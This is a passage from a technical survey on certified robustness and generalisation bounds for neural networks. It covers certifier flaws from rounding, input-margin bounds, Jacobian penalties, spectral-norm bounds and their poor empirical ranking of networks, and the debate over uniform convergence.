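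A bug in the program that computes a certificate can also make the certificate wrong. Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier for GloRo networks, with a machine-checked proof of its correctness, and in the process found exploitable flaws in the original implementation. Brau and colleagues recount a demonstration in which that implementation certified 98.42% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples within that distance were at least as common as the certificates. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), who built *Orthogonium*, a library of orthogonal and 1-Lipschitz layers, likewise report that their tests exposed critical errors in existing implementations.

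One weakness is that power iteration, the usual algorithm for computing the spectral norm, gives too small a value if stopped early. It repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector and measures how much the vector stretches, which is never more than the spectral norm. Because $L$ is in the denominator, underestimating the norm makes the certified radius too large. Gram iteration approaches the norm from above, so it gives a valid bound whenever it is stopped. It starts from the square root of the sum of squared singular values, which is never less than the largest singular value, and repeatedly squares the matrix so that the largest singular value dominates. For singular values of 1 and 0.9, the first estimate is 1.35, and after three squarings it is 1.01.

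Rounding is a subtler problem, because the certificate's proof assumes real numbers, while computers use floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits. A network in floating point is not Lipschitz, because rounding can shift its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray looked for cases in which the certifier of Tobler and colleagues, whose own arithmetic is exact, certified an image that the running network then misclassified after a permitted change. Murray found such cases for three normally trained networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and found none at the standard radii. The problem is worse at lower precision, with false certificates at radii of up to 0.009 in a 16-bit format. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, which rounds eight times more coarsely than that format, and Brau and colleagues caution that whether its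 Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors large. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel and the Lipschitz bound stays the same. In floating point, rounding the large intermediate values loses small digits that carry the signal. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, but for 24 of these Murray found a nearby image that the network labelled differently. With the same trick on CIFAR-10, 370 certificates were false, or 7.9% of those issued. Murray's own certifier adds a bound on the rounding error over the whole ball to the usual condition. It rejects all the certificates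 that these searches had refuted. Certified accuracy drops little except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network at higher precision recovers most of the loss.

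## Input margin and the bound on generalisation error

Within the certified radius of an input, the network's label cannot change. *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues, 2016) applies the same inequality to every training example to bound the generalisation error, the difference between a network's error rate on new data and on the training data. If a training example has a large input margin, the network also gives the right label to any new example of the same class within that margin. The bound then depends on how many training examples are needed for nearly every new example to have such a neighbour.

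### Dividing the data into cells

The framework is the algorithmic robustness of Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*. They call a training procedure $(K,\tau)$-robust if dividing the labelled examples into $K$ cells is enough to keep the loss on every example within $\tau$ of the loss on any training example in its cell. One has to choose the cells before seeing the training data. For $m$ independent training examples and a loss between 0 and 1, Xu and Mannor proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

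$$\text{generalisation error}\;\le\;\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2K\ln 2+2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

In classification, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate.

In the proof, the error on new data is a sum over cells of each cell's probability times the average loss inside it. The training error is a similar sum, with the share of training examples in each cell in place of its probability and the average loss on those examples in place of the average over the whole cell. Replacing the cell averages with the training averages changes the sum by at most $\tau$. Replacing the probabilities with the shares changes it by at most the sum of their absolute differences, which equals twice the largest excess of share over probability for any union of cells. There are $2^K$ unions, and for each of them the chance of an excess of at least $\lambda/2$ is at most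 $e^{-m\lambda^2/2}$. The sum of differences therefore reaches $\lambda$ with probability at most $2^Ke^{-m\lambda^2/2}$, and setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\lambda$ gives the square root. The network affects this term only through the number of cells.

Xu and Mannor distinguish robustness from algorithmic stability, which is yet another property called stability. Algorithmic stability compares two predictors whose training sets differ by one example, whereas robustness compares one predictor's losses on two nearby examples.

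### From margin to cells

Suppose the network labels every training example correctly, with an input margin greater than $\gamma$. Cover the set of inputs $\mathcal X$ with balls of radius $\gamma/2$, trim the overlaps so that each input belongs to one cell, and make a separate copy of each cell for each class. Two examples in the same cell then have the same label and lie at most $\gamma$ apart. If one of them is a training example, the network also labels the other correctly, so the loss is constant within that cell and $\tau=0$. With $N_{\mathcal Y}$ classes, there are $K=N_{\mathcal Y}\,N(\mathcal X,\gamma/2)$ cells, where $N(\mathcal X,\gamma/2)$ is the covering number.

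The network can therefore err only on new examples whose cell contains no training example. The bound limits the total probability of these empty cells.

For data on a smooth $k$-dimensional surface, the covering number at radius $\rho$ is at most $(C_M/\rho)^k$, where the constant $C_M$ reflects the surface's size and shape. Inserting this gives the bound of Sokolić and colleagues:

$$\text{generalisation error}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2\; N_{\mathcal Y}\;2^{k+1}\,C_M^k}{\gamma^k\,m}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

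The theorem requires the cells to be chosen in advance, but the margin is known only after training. Xu and Mannor solve this by proving a version that holds for all $K$ at once, with $\ln(K(K+1)/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$. This increases the bound only slightly, because $K$ itself is already under the root. The requirement that every training example have the margin can also be relaxed. Under a weaker condition called pseudo-robustness, each example without the margin adds at most $1/m$ to the bound.

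### From Jacobian to margin

Computing input margins exactly is impractical for a large network, so Sokolić and colleagues bound them from below. The change in the scores between two inputs equals the average Jacobian along the line between them, multiplied by the difference of the inputs. The scores therefore move at most as far as the input does, times the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian $J$ on that line. Before the label can change, the scores must reach a boundary where two classes tie. If $o$ is the distance from the scores of $x$ to the nearest such boundary, the input margin $\gamma(x)$ satisfies

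$$\gamma(x)\;\ge\;\frac{o}{\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\gamma(x)}\|J(x')\|}\;\ge\;\frac{o}{\sup_{x'\in\mathrm{conv}(\mathcal X)}\|J(x')\|}\;\ge\;\frac{o}{\prod_l\|W_l\|}\;\ge\;\frac{o}{\prod_l\|W_l\|_F}.$$

The first bound is the tightest, but it cannot be used directly because it takes a supremum over a ball whose radius is the unknown margin. The second replaces the ball with the convex hull of the data, which contains every point on a line between two inputs. The third uses the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is loose in trained networks. The fourth uses Frobenius norms, the square roots of the sums of squared entries, and can be far looser. An orthogonal matrix of width 784 has spectral norm 1 and Frobenius norm 28, so for four such layers the third bound divides $o$ by 1 and the fourth by 614,656.

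The paper has the wrong constant in its definition of $o$. It sets $o$ to $\sqrt2$ times the score gap $\Delta$, but the distance from the scores to the boundary is $\Delta/\sqrt2$, for the same reason that the certified radius contains a $\sqrt2$. The proof in the appendix assumes that the vector used to take the difference of two scores has length 1, but the paper's definition gives it length 2. The printed margin bounds are therefore twice as large as they should be. For example, the network $f(x)=(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, where $x$ is a single number, has a Jacobian of norm 1. At $x=1$ the score gap is $\sqrt2$ and the boundary is at distance 1, but the printed formula gives a margin of at least 2. With the right constant, the second and third bounds agree with the certified radius $\Delta/(\sqrt2L)$.

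The paper makes another slip when it turns the margin bounds into constraints on the weights. Guaranteeing a margin $\gamma$ requires a Jacobian norm below $o/\gamma$, but the paper gives the limit as $\gamma\,o$. Taken literally, this limit would allow a more sensitive network when a larger margin is required.

After both corrections, the margin is still at least a constant times the score gap divided by the Jacobian norm, and the bound on the generalisation error still falls as $1/\sqrt m$. The numbers change, however, because halving $\gamma$ multiplies the leading term by $2^{k/2}$, which is 32 for ten-dimensional data.

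### Independence of depth

The number of layers does not appear in the bound, which Sokolić and colleagues present as its main advance. They compare it with an earlier bound by Neyshabur and colleagues, which has a factor of $2^{L-1}$ for a network of $L$ layers and so grows with depth even if the product of the weight norms stays the same.

Two networks of different depth have the same bound if they have the same margin on the same data, but depth can change the margin through the score gap and the Jacobian. With orthogonal weight matrices, the product of spectral norms is 1 at any depth. In the networks Sokolić and colleagues inspected, every spectral norm was greater than 1, so the product grows as layers are added. The bound also grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, which is a severe problem.

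### The bound in numbers

With ten classes, data of dimension $k=10$, $C_M=1$ and a margin of 0.5, there are $10\times4^{10}$ cells, about 10.5 million. A training set of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's, leaves at least 99.5% of them empty. The leading term of the bound is then about 17. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not constrain this network's error. Reducing the leading term to 0.1 would take about 1.5 billion examples.

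A larger margin would not be enough. With $C_M=1$, a single ball of radius 1 covers all the data, so no two examples are more than 2 apart. Two examples of different classes therefore cannot both have margins above 1, because the point halfway between them would need both labels. Even at this limit, $\gamma=1$, the leading term is 0.53. A lower dimension helps much more. With the margin back at 0.5, the leading term is 0.07 in two dimensions, 0.27 in four and 1.07 in six.

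The bound is loose partly because the general theorem also covers losses that vary within a cell. If training always achieves the margin, only empty cells can contribute to the error, so a more direct count is possible. A cell of probability $p$ stays empty with probability $(1-p)^m$, and $p(1-p)^m$ is never more than $1/(em)$, where $e\approx2.718$. The expected error is therefore at most $K/(em)$, which falls as $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$. A bound of 0.1 then requires about 39 million examples instead of 1.5 billion. With 50,000 examples, however, the bound is still 77.

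### Penalising the Jacobian

A bound too loose to predict an error rate may still suggest a good way to train. The theory favours large input margins, but Guo and Zhang (2021) point out in their survey, *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, that ordinary training does not reliably produce them. Gradient descent does approach the largest possible margin for linear networks on separable data, but with the usual loss the shortfall shrinks only as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

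Sokolić and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss, proportional to

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\|J(x_i)\|_F^2.$$

The penalty uses the Jacobian's Frobenius norm, which is never less than its spectral norm, because the Frobenius norm is easier to differentiate. Each row of the Jacobian is the gradient of one output, so the penalty needs an extra gradient for every class. In a test on MNIST, this made each training step ten times slower. A faster version uses one randomly chosen class per example and takes gradients with respect to each layer's input instead of the image. On ImageNet, it lengthened each step by 58%.

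The penalty does not enforce the theorem's condition. It averages over the training examples, while the theorem requires a margin at each one. It also measures the Jacobian only at the examples. The Jacobian of a ReLU network is constant within each of many small regions and jumps at their edges, so a low value at a training example does not limit the value just across the nearest edge.

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, justify the penalty differently. To first order, an attacker who moves the input by at most $\varepsilon$ can raise the loss by at most $\varepsilon L_\ell\|J\|_F$, where $L_\ell$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the scores (at most $\sqrt2$ for the usual cross-entropy loss). This bound is at most $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(1+L_\ell^2\|J\|_F^2)$, so the loss plus a Jacobian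 penalty is approximately an upper bound on the loss under attack. On MNIST, Wu and Li found that lowering the Jacobian norm can improve generalisation both with and without attacks. Their theoretical guarantee is for the penalised loss, so it applies to real attacks only as far as the first-order approximation holds.

The table gives test accuracies from Sokolić and colleagues. The MNIST baseline already used weight decay, a standard penalty on the size of the weights. The first CIFAR-10 network used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using statistics of the current batch of examples.

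| Data and network | Training examples | Without Jacobian penalty | With Jacobian penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1,000 | 94.00% | 96.03% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50,000 | 99.10% | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2,500 | 60.86% | 66.15% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 10,000 | 76.35% | 80.57% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 50,000 | 87.44% | 88.95% |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 2,500 | 55.69% | 62.79% |
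| CIFAR-10, residual, altered copies added | 50,000 | 93.34% | 94.32% |

The penalty improves accuracy by the most percentage points when data are scarce. On the convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the gain falls from 5.3 points with 2,500 examples to 1.5 with 50,000. The share of errors that the penalty removes changes little, falling from 14% to 12% on that network and from 34% to 28% on MNIST.

On ImageNet, the penalty cut the generalisation error of an 18-layer residual network, trained on reduced-size images, from 61.5 to 23.8 points. Of this 37.7-point drop, 30.3 points came from lower accuracy on the training data and only 7.4 from higher accuracy on the test data. When the training data also included randomly cropped and recoloured copies of the images, the penalty cut the generalisation error from 13.1 to 12.0 points and raised test accuracy only from 46.75% to 47.51%.

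In a test on images of hand gestures, the network trained with the penalty reached 97.5% on people it had seen in training. On new people it reached 46.8%, against 45.1% without the penalty. The theorem does not cover results on new people, since it assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data.

All these results support the penalty as a training method, but they are weak evidence for the bound, because a lower Jacobian norm could improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to covering numbers.

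### Depth and the measured Jacobian

Sokolić and colleagues also measured how the Jacobian changes with depth. They trained fully connected networks of two to five layers on 5,000 MNIST digits, without the penalty but with weight normalisation, which fixes the length of each row of a weight matrix. Almost all the networks fitted the training digits perfectly, and accuracy on new digits rose with depth and width. The margin bounds based on products of weight norms predict the opposite, since these products grow with depth. The largest Jacobian norm on the training digits fell with depth, and Sokolić and colleagues argue that this explains the better generalisation. But the largest norm on the test digits rose with depth.

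The rise is a problem for this explanation. According to the theory, the network classifies a new example correctly because a training example of the same class lies within $\gamma$ of it. The Jacobian at the new example is then included in the supremum in the first margin bound. A test digit with a large Jacobian therefore either weakens that bound or lies too far from the training digits for the argument to apply. The measurements are maxima, so the problem may be confined to a few digits.

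The fall on the training digits may also come simply from the softmax at the end of these networks, which becomes almost flat when the probability of one class is close to 1. For two classes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, the spectral norm of its Jacobian is $2p(1-p)$, which is 0.5 at $p=0.5$ and 0.02 at $p=0.99$. The deeper networks gave even the hardest training digit nearly the largest gap between classes that a softmax allows. That confidence alone makes the Jacobian small at the training digits, but the Jacobian may be small only close to them.

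### Counting only the occupied cells

Most of the 10.5 million cells in the worked example are empty, which suggests counting only the others. For the least favourable distribution this cannot help, since Qian and colleagues proved in 2020 that the $\sqrt K$ is then unavoidable. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, get around this by letting the bound depend on the training data. If $T$ is the number of cells that contain at least one training example, their bound for a loss between 0 and 1 is

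$$\tau+(\sqrt2+1)\sqrt{\frac{T\ln(2K/\delta)}{m}}+\frac{2T\ln(2K/\delta)}{m}.$$

The bound now depends on the total number of cells only through its logarithm. The proof mainly uses the fact that the probabilities of the occupied and empty cells sum to one, so a lower bound on the total probability of the occupied cells gives an upper bound on that of the empty cells. If the cells' probabilities fall off exponentially, $T$ grows only logarithmically with $m$.

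Kawaguchi and colleagues name the bound of Sokolić and colleagues as a direct application. In the worked example, with $\delta=0.01$, the new bound is below 1 only if the 50,000 training examples occupy fewer than about 250 cells, which means an average of more than about 200 examples per cell. The bound cannot be below 0.17, because the ten classes occupy at least ten cells.

Kawaguchi and colleagues compared $T$ with $K$ for real images. One of their partitions divides each pixel's range into ten steps, which gives $10^{784}$ cells for MNIST. At most 60,000 of these can contain a training digit, so $T$ is far smaller than $K$. But $\ln K$ is still about 1,800, and the bound is below 1 only if all 60,000 digits fall into three or fewer cells.

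Kawaguchi and colleagues also tried much coarser cells, which group images by a few random weighted averages of their pixels. Fewer than 30 of 100 cells then contained training images. They conclude that their bound is much tighter here too, but with 100 cells, 60,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$, it is tighter only if the images occupy at most two cells. The square root in Xu and Mannor's bound is about 0.05, while the new terms add up to 0.18 with 29 occupied cells. This comparison leaves out $\tau$, which is the same in both bounds. Coarse cells tend to make $\tau$ large, since one misclassified image in a cell with a correctly classified training image is enough to raise it to 1.

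### Averaging instead of taking the worst case

Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, prove that finer cells do not always fix the problem with $\tau$. When two classes overlap, so that very similar inputs can belong to either, even the best possible classifier makes some mistakes in the overlap. However finely one divides the overlap, some cell contains both a mistake and a correct answer. Once a training example falls into such a cell, $\tau$ is 1, and the bound is useless for any number of examples.

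Than and colleagues replace this worst case with averages. For each cell, they take the average difference between the loss on its training examples and the loss elsewhere in the cell, and weight the cell by its share of the training data. They tested the resulting bound on 20 publicly available ImageNet networks, with 10,000 cells centred on randomly chosen validation images. The bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues was between 1.34 and 1.53. Averaging over the cells while keeping the worst case within each one made almost no difference. Averaging within the cells as well gave values from 0.55 to 0.92, and a still tighter version gave 0.44 to 0.63. The networks' actual error rates were between 16% and 30%.

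These values depend on more than the training data, because Than and colleagues estimated the averages from the 50,000 validation images. Anyone with that many held-out images can measure the error rate on them directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent observations, the true rate is then at most 0.7 percentage points above the measured one, with 99% confidence. The averaged bounds are therefore more useful for locating a network's errors than for predicting how many there will be.

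*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives a bound that one can compute exactly for a trained network. The bound was below 1 for every ImageNet-scale network tested. One part of it measures how the data spread over the cells, and another measures how the network behaves inside each cell. The bound becomes loose when the cells match the data poorly or there are few examples.

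The averaged bounds of Than and colleagues contain neither an input margin nor a Lipschitz constant. In bounds that keep a measure of sensitivity, the dependence on the number of cells $K$ has been harder to reduce. For example, Than and colleagues discuss a bound by Hou and colleagues that uses a separate Lipschitz constant for each cell but still includes a term $\sqrt{K/m}$.

Jia, Li and colleagues (2019) derive a bound in *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks* that depends on all the singular values of each weight matrix, so it penalises contraction as well as expansion. The bound is lowest when the singular values of each matrix are equal, which is a theoretical argument for orthogonal weights. In their experiments, keeping all singular values in a narrow band around 1 consistently improved accuracy on new images. But the cells in their proof shrink as the spectral norms grow, and they note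 that the bound becomes vacuous on very hard tasks, such as fitting random labels.

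## Whether sensitivity predicts generalisation in trained networks

The bound of Sokolić and colleagues is based on the number of cells of inputs, so it grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Other bounds are based on the number of networks instead and don't depend explicitly on the dimension of the data. They contain the product of the layers' spectral norms, which is the simplest upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. These bounds are easy to compute for a trained network, so researchers have tested on thousands of networks whether low values go with good generalisation.

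### Dividing the score gap by the norms

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, consider a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_D$, trained on $m$ examples whose root-mean-square length is $B$. They prove that, with high probability and for every required score gap $g>0$, the error rate on new data is at most

$$\hat R_g+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{B\,R}{g\sqrt m}\right),\qquad R=\prod_{l=1}^{D}\|W_l\|\left(\sum_{l=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\|W_l-M_l\|_{2,1}}{\|W_l\|}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}.$$

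The first term, $\hat R_g$, is the share of training examples on which the right class does not lead by more than $g$. The notation $\tilde O$ hides constants, logarithms and a small term for the confidence level. The second factor of $R$ measures how far each weight matrix lies from a reference matrix $M_l$, relative to the weight matrix's spectral norm. Here $\|\cdot\|_{2,1}$ is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's rows. The reference matrices must be fixed before training. Zero is a simple choice, and the identity suits residual layers.

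Vaishnavh Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), explains why the bound has to divide the gap by the norms. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 100 makes every score gap 100 times larger but changes no predicted label. Repeating this would drive a bound that contained $g$ but not the norms to zero. Putting the product of norms in the numerator prevents this, because the product grows by the same factor as the gap.

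Up to a factor of $\sqrt2$, the ratio of $g$ to the product of norms is the certified radius given by that product. The proof, however, uses the Lipschitz constant to limit how errors in the weights spread through the network, and makes no use of an input's neighbours. It replaces each weight matrix with the nearest one from a finite list, and the later layers amplify the resulting error by at most the product of their norms. If the product is small, a short list is enough, and a short list of networks cannot fit arbitrary labels.

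The bound is poor even for an ideal network. With five orthogonal layers of width 1,000, inputs of length 1 and reference matrices of zero, the product of norms is 1, but the second factor is $5^{3/2}\times1000$, or about 11,200. The score vector has length at most 1, so no gap between scores exceeds $\sqrt2$. With 50,000 examples, the second term of the bound is therefore at least 35, before constants and logarithms. When the reference is zero, orthogonal matrices make the second factor as large as it can be for a given spectral norm, even though they suit certification best.

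### Adding noise to the weights

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) derives a similar formula from PAC-Bayes theorems. These theorems bound the average error of networks drawn at random from a distribution that may depend on the training data. The bound is the training error plus a penalty for the distance between this distribution and a prior, which is fixed in advance. The paper adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the learned weights $w$, and its prior is the same noise centred on zero. The penalty then depends on $\|w\|^2/2\sigma^2$, so more noise makes it smaller.

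The noise must not change the labels, and this is where the spectral norms enter. If the noise $U_l$ in each layer has a spectral norm of at most $\|W_l\|/D$, the scores for an input of length at most $B$ move by at most

$$e\,B\prod_{l}\|W_l\|\;\sum_{l}\frac{\|U_l\|}{\|W_l\|}.$$

A network with a small product therefore tolerates more noise. Neyshabur and colleagues choose $\sigma$ so that, with probability at least one half, no score moves by more than $g/4$. For layers of width $h$, the second term of the bound becomes

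$$\tilde O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2D^2h\,\prod_l\|W_l\|^2\,\sum_l\|W_l\|_F^2/\|W_l\|^2}{g^2\,m}}\right).$$

The proof is simpler, but the result is never better than the final version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues, ignoring logarithmic factors. Neyshabur and colleagues also compare their bound with one based on counting parameters, which is about $\sqrt{D^2h^2/m}$. In the most favourable case, their bound is smaller only if each Frobenius norm is well below $\sqrt{h/D}$ times the spectral norm. Orthogonal matrices don't meet this condition, since their Frobenius norm is $\sqrt h$ times their spectral norm. For the five-layer example, counting parameters gives about 22, which is lower than 35 but also useless.

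### Products of norms rank networks backwards

A bound that is far too large could still rank networks correctly by how well they generalise. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 once with the true labels and once with random ones, which a network can only memorise. The distributions of score gaps looked similar, but when they divided the gaps by $R$ and the size of the data, those of the network with random labels were clearly smaller. During training, the product of norms rose with the generalisation error. It kept rising after the error levelled off, but dividing it by the gap removed the growth.

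Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, set a harder test than telling a network that has memorised noise from one that has learned, which is easy. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with all 2,187 combinations of seven training settings, such as depth, learning rate and batch size, each of which took one of three values. They stopped training each network at the same low loss, so nearly all the networks fitted the training data and differed mainly in how well they generalised.

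For each measure they computed Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks correctly by generalisation error, $-1$ if it ranks every pair wrongly, and about 0 if its ranking is no better than chance. The table gives the overall value and the average values when only one setting varies. Dropout switches off random neurons during training.

| Measure | Overall $\tau$ | Depth only | Dropout only | Learning rate only |
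|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrally normalised bound | −0.537 | −0.908 | −0.762 | −0.665 |
| Distance of weights from their initial values | −0.263 | 0.526 | −0.833 | −0.718 |
| Inverse of the score gap | 0.124 | 0.758 | −0.593 | 0.234 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.270 | 0.049 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.824 | 0.148 | 0.762 |

Leaving ties aside, a $\tau$ of $-0.537$ means that the spectral bound ranked about 23% of the pairs correctly. Its correlation with generalisation had the wrong sign for all seven settings. With its sign reversed, the bound would have beaten every other measure in the table. Jiang and colleagues found that most of this information concerned depth. Deeper networks had larger bounds but generalised better.

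The two best measures in the table also describe sensitivity in some form. The path norm multiplies the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, adds up the products and takes the square root. Unlike the product of spectral norms, it stays the same when one rescales the weights into and out of a ReLU neuron without changing the network's outputs. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights can raise the training error to 10%, so it describes stability under changes to the weights rather than to the input.

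A measure that predicts generalisation well on average can still fail systematically. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, 2020) compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks, trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of house numbers. They grouped the pairs by the one setting in which the two networks differed, for example depth 2 against depth 3, and discarded differences in error that were within the noise. For every measure, they found at least one such change whose effect it predicted wrongly in every run. Spectral measures again did poorly on average, and path norms did well.

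Some of these tests contained little to predict because width hardly affected generalisation. Of 4,000 comparisons in which only the width changed, 328 remained after Dziugaite and colleagues removed the noisy ones. Most measures did predict the effect of more training data. A measure that fails for one change of depth may still be useful elsewhere, so the result is stronger evidence against using these measures as general explanations than against using them as rough guides.

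### Sensitivity near the data

Unlike these two comparisons, *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) directly studied the Jacobian with respect to the input, the quantity in the theory of Sokolić and colleagues. Novak and colleagues trained 335,671 fully connected networks, with widths from 1 to 65,536 and up to 65 layers, and kept those that fitted the training data. For CIFAR-10 this left 2,160. For each one they averaged the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian over the test images.

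Networks with a lower average Jacobian norm generally had a smaller generalisation error on all the image datasets tested. Plots show this relationship, but no correlation coefficient is given. When pairs of networks differed in one respect, such as training on true or random labels, or with small batches or the full training set, the change that improved generalisation also lowered the Jacobian norm.

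The same study helps to explain why a global bound does badly. Novak's group moved the input of an MNIST network along an ellipse through three training digits. The Jacobian norm fell sharply near each digit and rose between them. A bound based on the product of weight norms must also hold in the steep regions between the digits, where real inputs rarely fall.

However, the measure also reflects how confident the network is. Novak and colleagues took the Jacobian of the class probabilities, after the softmax, and mention that the Jacobian of the raw scores predicted test performance less well. The softmax is almost flat where the network is confident, so a network with low confidence on many test images has a large average Jacobian norm, and low-confidence answers are more often wrong. Part of the correlation could therefore arise even if the raw scores of all the networks were equally steep.

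The relation is also weaker for single images. The network misclassified most of the points with the highest Jacobian norms, but some misclassified points had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones. The network was confident in these wrong predictions, which made its output very stable near those points.

The average sensitivity over test images can be computed without labels, but it requires new inputs, so it is not a bound that can be computed from the training data alone. This average also describes the response to random noise. Sokolić and colleagues instead measured the largest Jacobian norm on test digits and found that it rose with depth while accuracy improved.

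Another data-based approach uses margins at several layers. In an earlier study, Yiding Jiang and colleagues predicted generalisation well with a linear formula based on margins at hidden layers. But they had to fit the formula's coefficients on trained networks, and all the networks they compared had the same depth. Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, tried measures without fitted coefficients in a public competition. Measures scored higher if they revealed more about generalisation once the training settings were known.

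One of the measures Morwani and colleagues tested was the all-layer margin, the smallest combined disturbance of all the layers' outputs that changes the label. It scored 12.79 on the public tasks, against 5.95 for a measure built from spectral norms and 1.93 for an estimate of the input margin. On the development tasks, the input margin scored 7.36, the all-layer margin 3.30 and the spectral measure 2.11. On the final, hidden tasks, their best measure was how much each layer amplifies noise in its input, which scored 6.51. That entry came fifth in the competition, but it scored only 0.67 on one of the four hidden tasks. Morwani and colleagues conclude that the most predictive measure depends on the task. Local measures have a better record than products of norms, but none of them is reliable.

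### The case against uniform convergence

Some failures may come from the method of proof. The bounds of Bartlett and of Neyshabur rely on uniform convergence, meaning that training error and true error are close for all networks in some class at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter reported that several such bounds increase with training set size, while the actual error falls. Dziugaite and colleagues later found the same for bounds that use Frobenius norms in some shallow, narrow networks.

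Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed a problem on which every bound of this kind must fail. With constants chosen for convenience, each input has a signal part $yu$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label and $u$ is a fixed vector with $\|u\|^2=1/m$, and a noise part $z$, a random $N$-dimensional vector of length about 2. One step of gradient descent from zero on $m$ examples gives a linear classifier with weights $mu$ for the signal and $\sum_i y_iz_i$ for the noise.

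On a new example, the signal contributes 1 to the score in favour of the right label. The noise contributes a random amount of size about $4\sqrt{m/N}$, which is 0.04 if $N$ is 10,000 times $m$, so the classifier is almost never wrong. On a training example, the weights also contain a copy of that example's noise, which adds $\|z_i\|^2=4$ and brings the score to about 5.

If we reverse the noise part of every training example but keep the signal and the label, the score becomes $1-4=-3$, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed set is exactly as likely a training set as the original. A uniform convergence bound has to hold on nearly every training set, for all the classifiers produced from any of these sets. It must therefore cover this classifier on the reversed set, where its training error is 100% although its true error is near zero. This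 makes the bound close to 1, even if it covers only classifiers that the training procedure would produce.

They found similar behaviour in a ReLU network that learned to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. The network classified new points well, but when they moved each training point across to the other sphere, it kept the old label, which was now wrong. The decision boundary had the right shape overall but bulged outwards around the training points.

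Researchers who replied accept the example but dispute how much it rules out. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Jeffrey Negrea, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy, 2020) compares the learned classifier with a simpler surrogate for which uniform convergence holds, and separately bounds the difference between the two. In the example above, the classifier that keeps only the signal weights would work as the surrogate, since it makes no errors.

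In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020), Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro restrict the requirement to predictors with zero training error. They show that, for a linear regression problem, this weaker form explains why the solution of smallest norm works, whereas the usual form cannot. The restriction also excludes the problematic pair in the example, because the error on the reversed set is 100%. The critique therefore applies to bounds that control the difference between training and true error in both directions for a whole class. It does not show that sensitivity is irrelevant to generalisation.

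### Bounds for networks in use

Bounds built on spectral norms are still far too large to be useful. For AlexNet, the second term of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues exceeds a million, given a product of spectral norms of 5.6 million, 1.28 million training images, inputs of length about 100 and a gap of 10. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) restates the bound of Neyshabur's group and treats the squared product as an indicator of the global Lipschitz constant, although the true constant can be far smaller.

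Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found that even the path norm depends heavily on the optimiser and learning rate. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on small images of clothing. With ordinary gradient descent, the path norm began near 100,000 and fell steadily as they added data. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold brought the norm back above 100,000, yet the test error barely changed.

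One reason is that many modern networks normalise the values inside them, so the overall scale of many weights does not affect the output. Zhang and Louis prove that one can choose the learning rate and weight decay so that the weights grow enormously during training while the network computes the same function at every step. Any measure that depends on the size of these weights then grows too.

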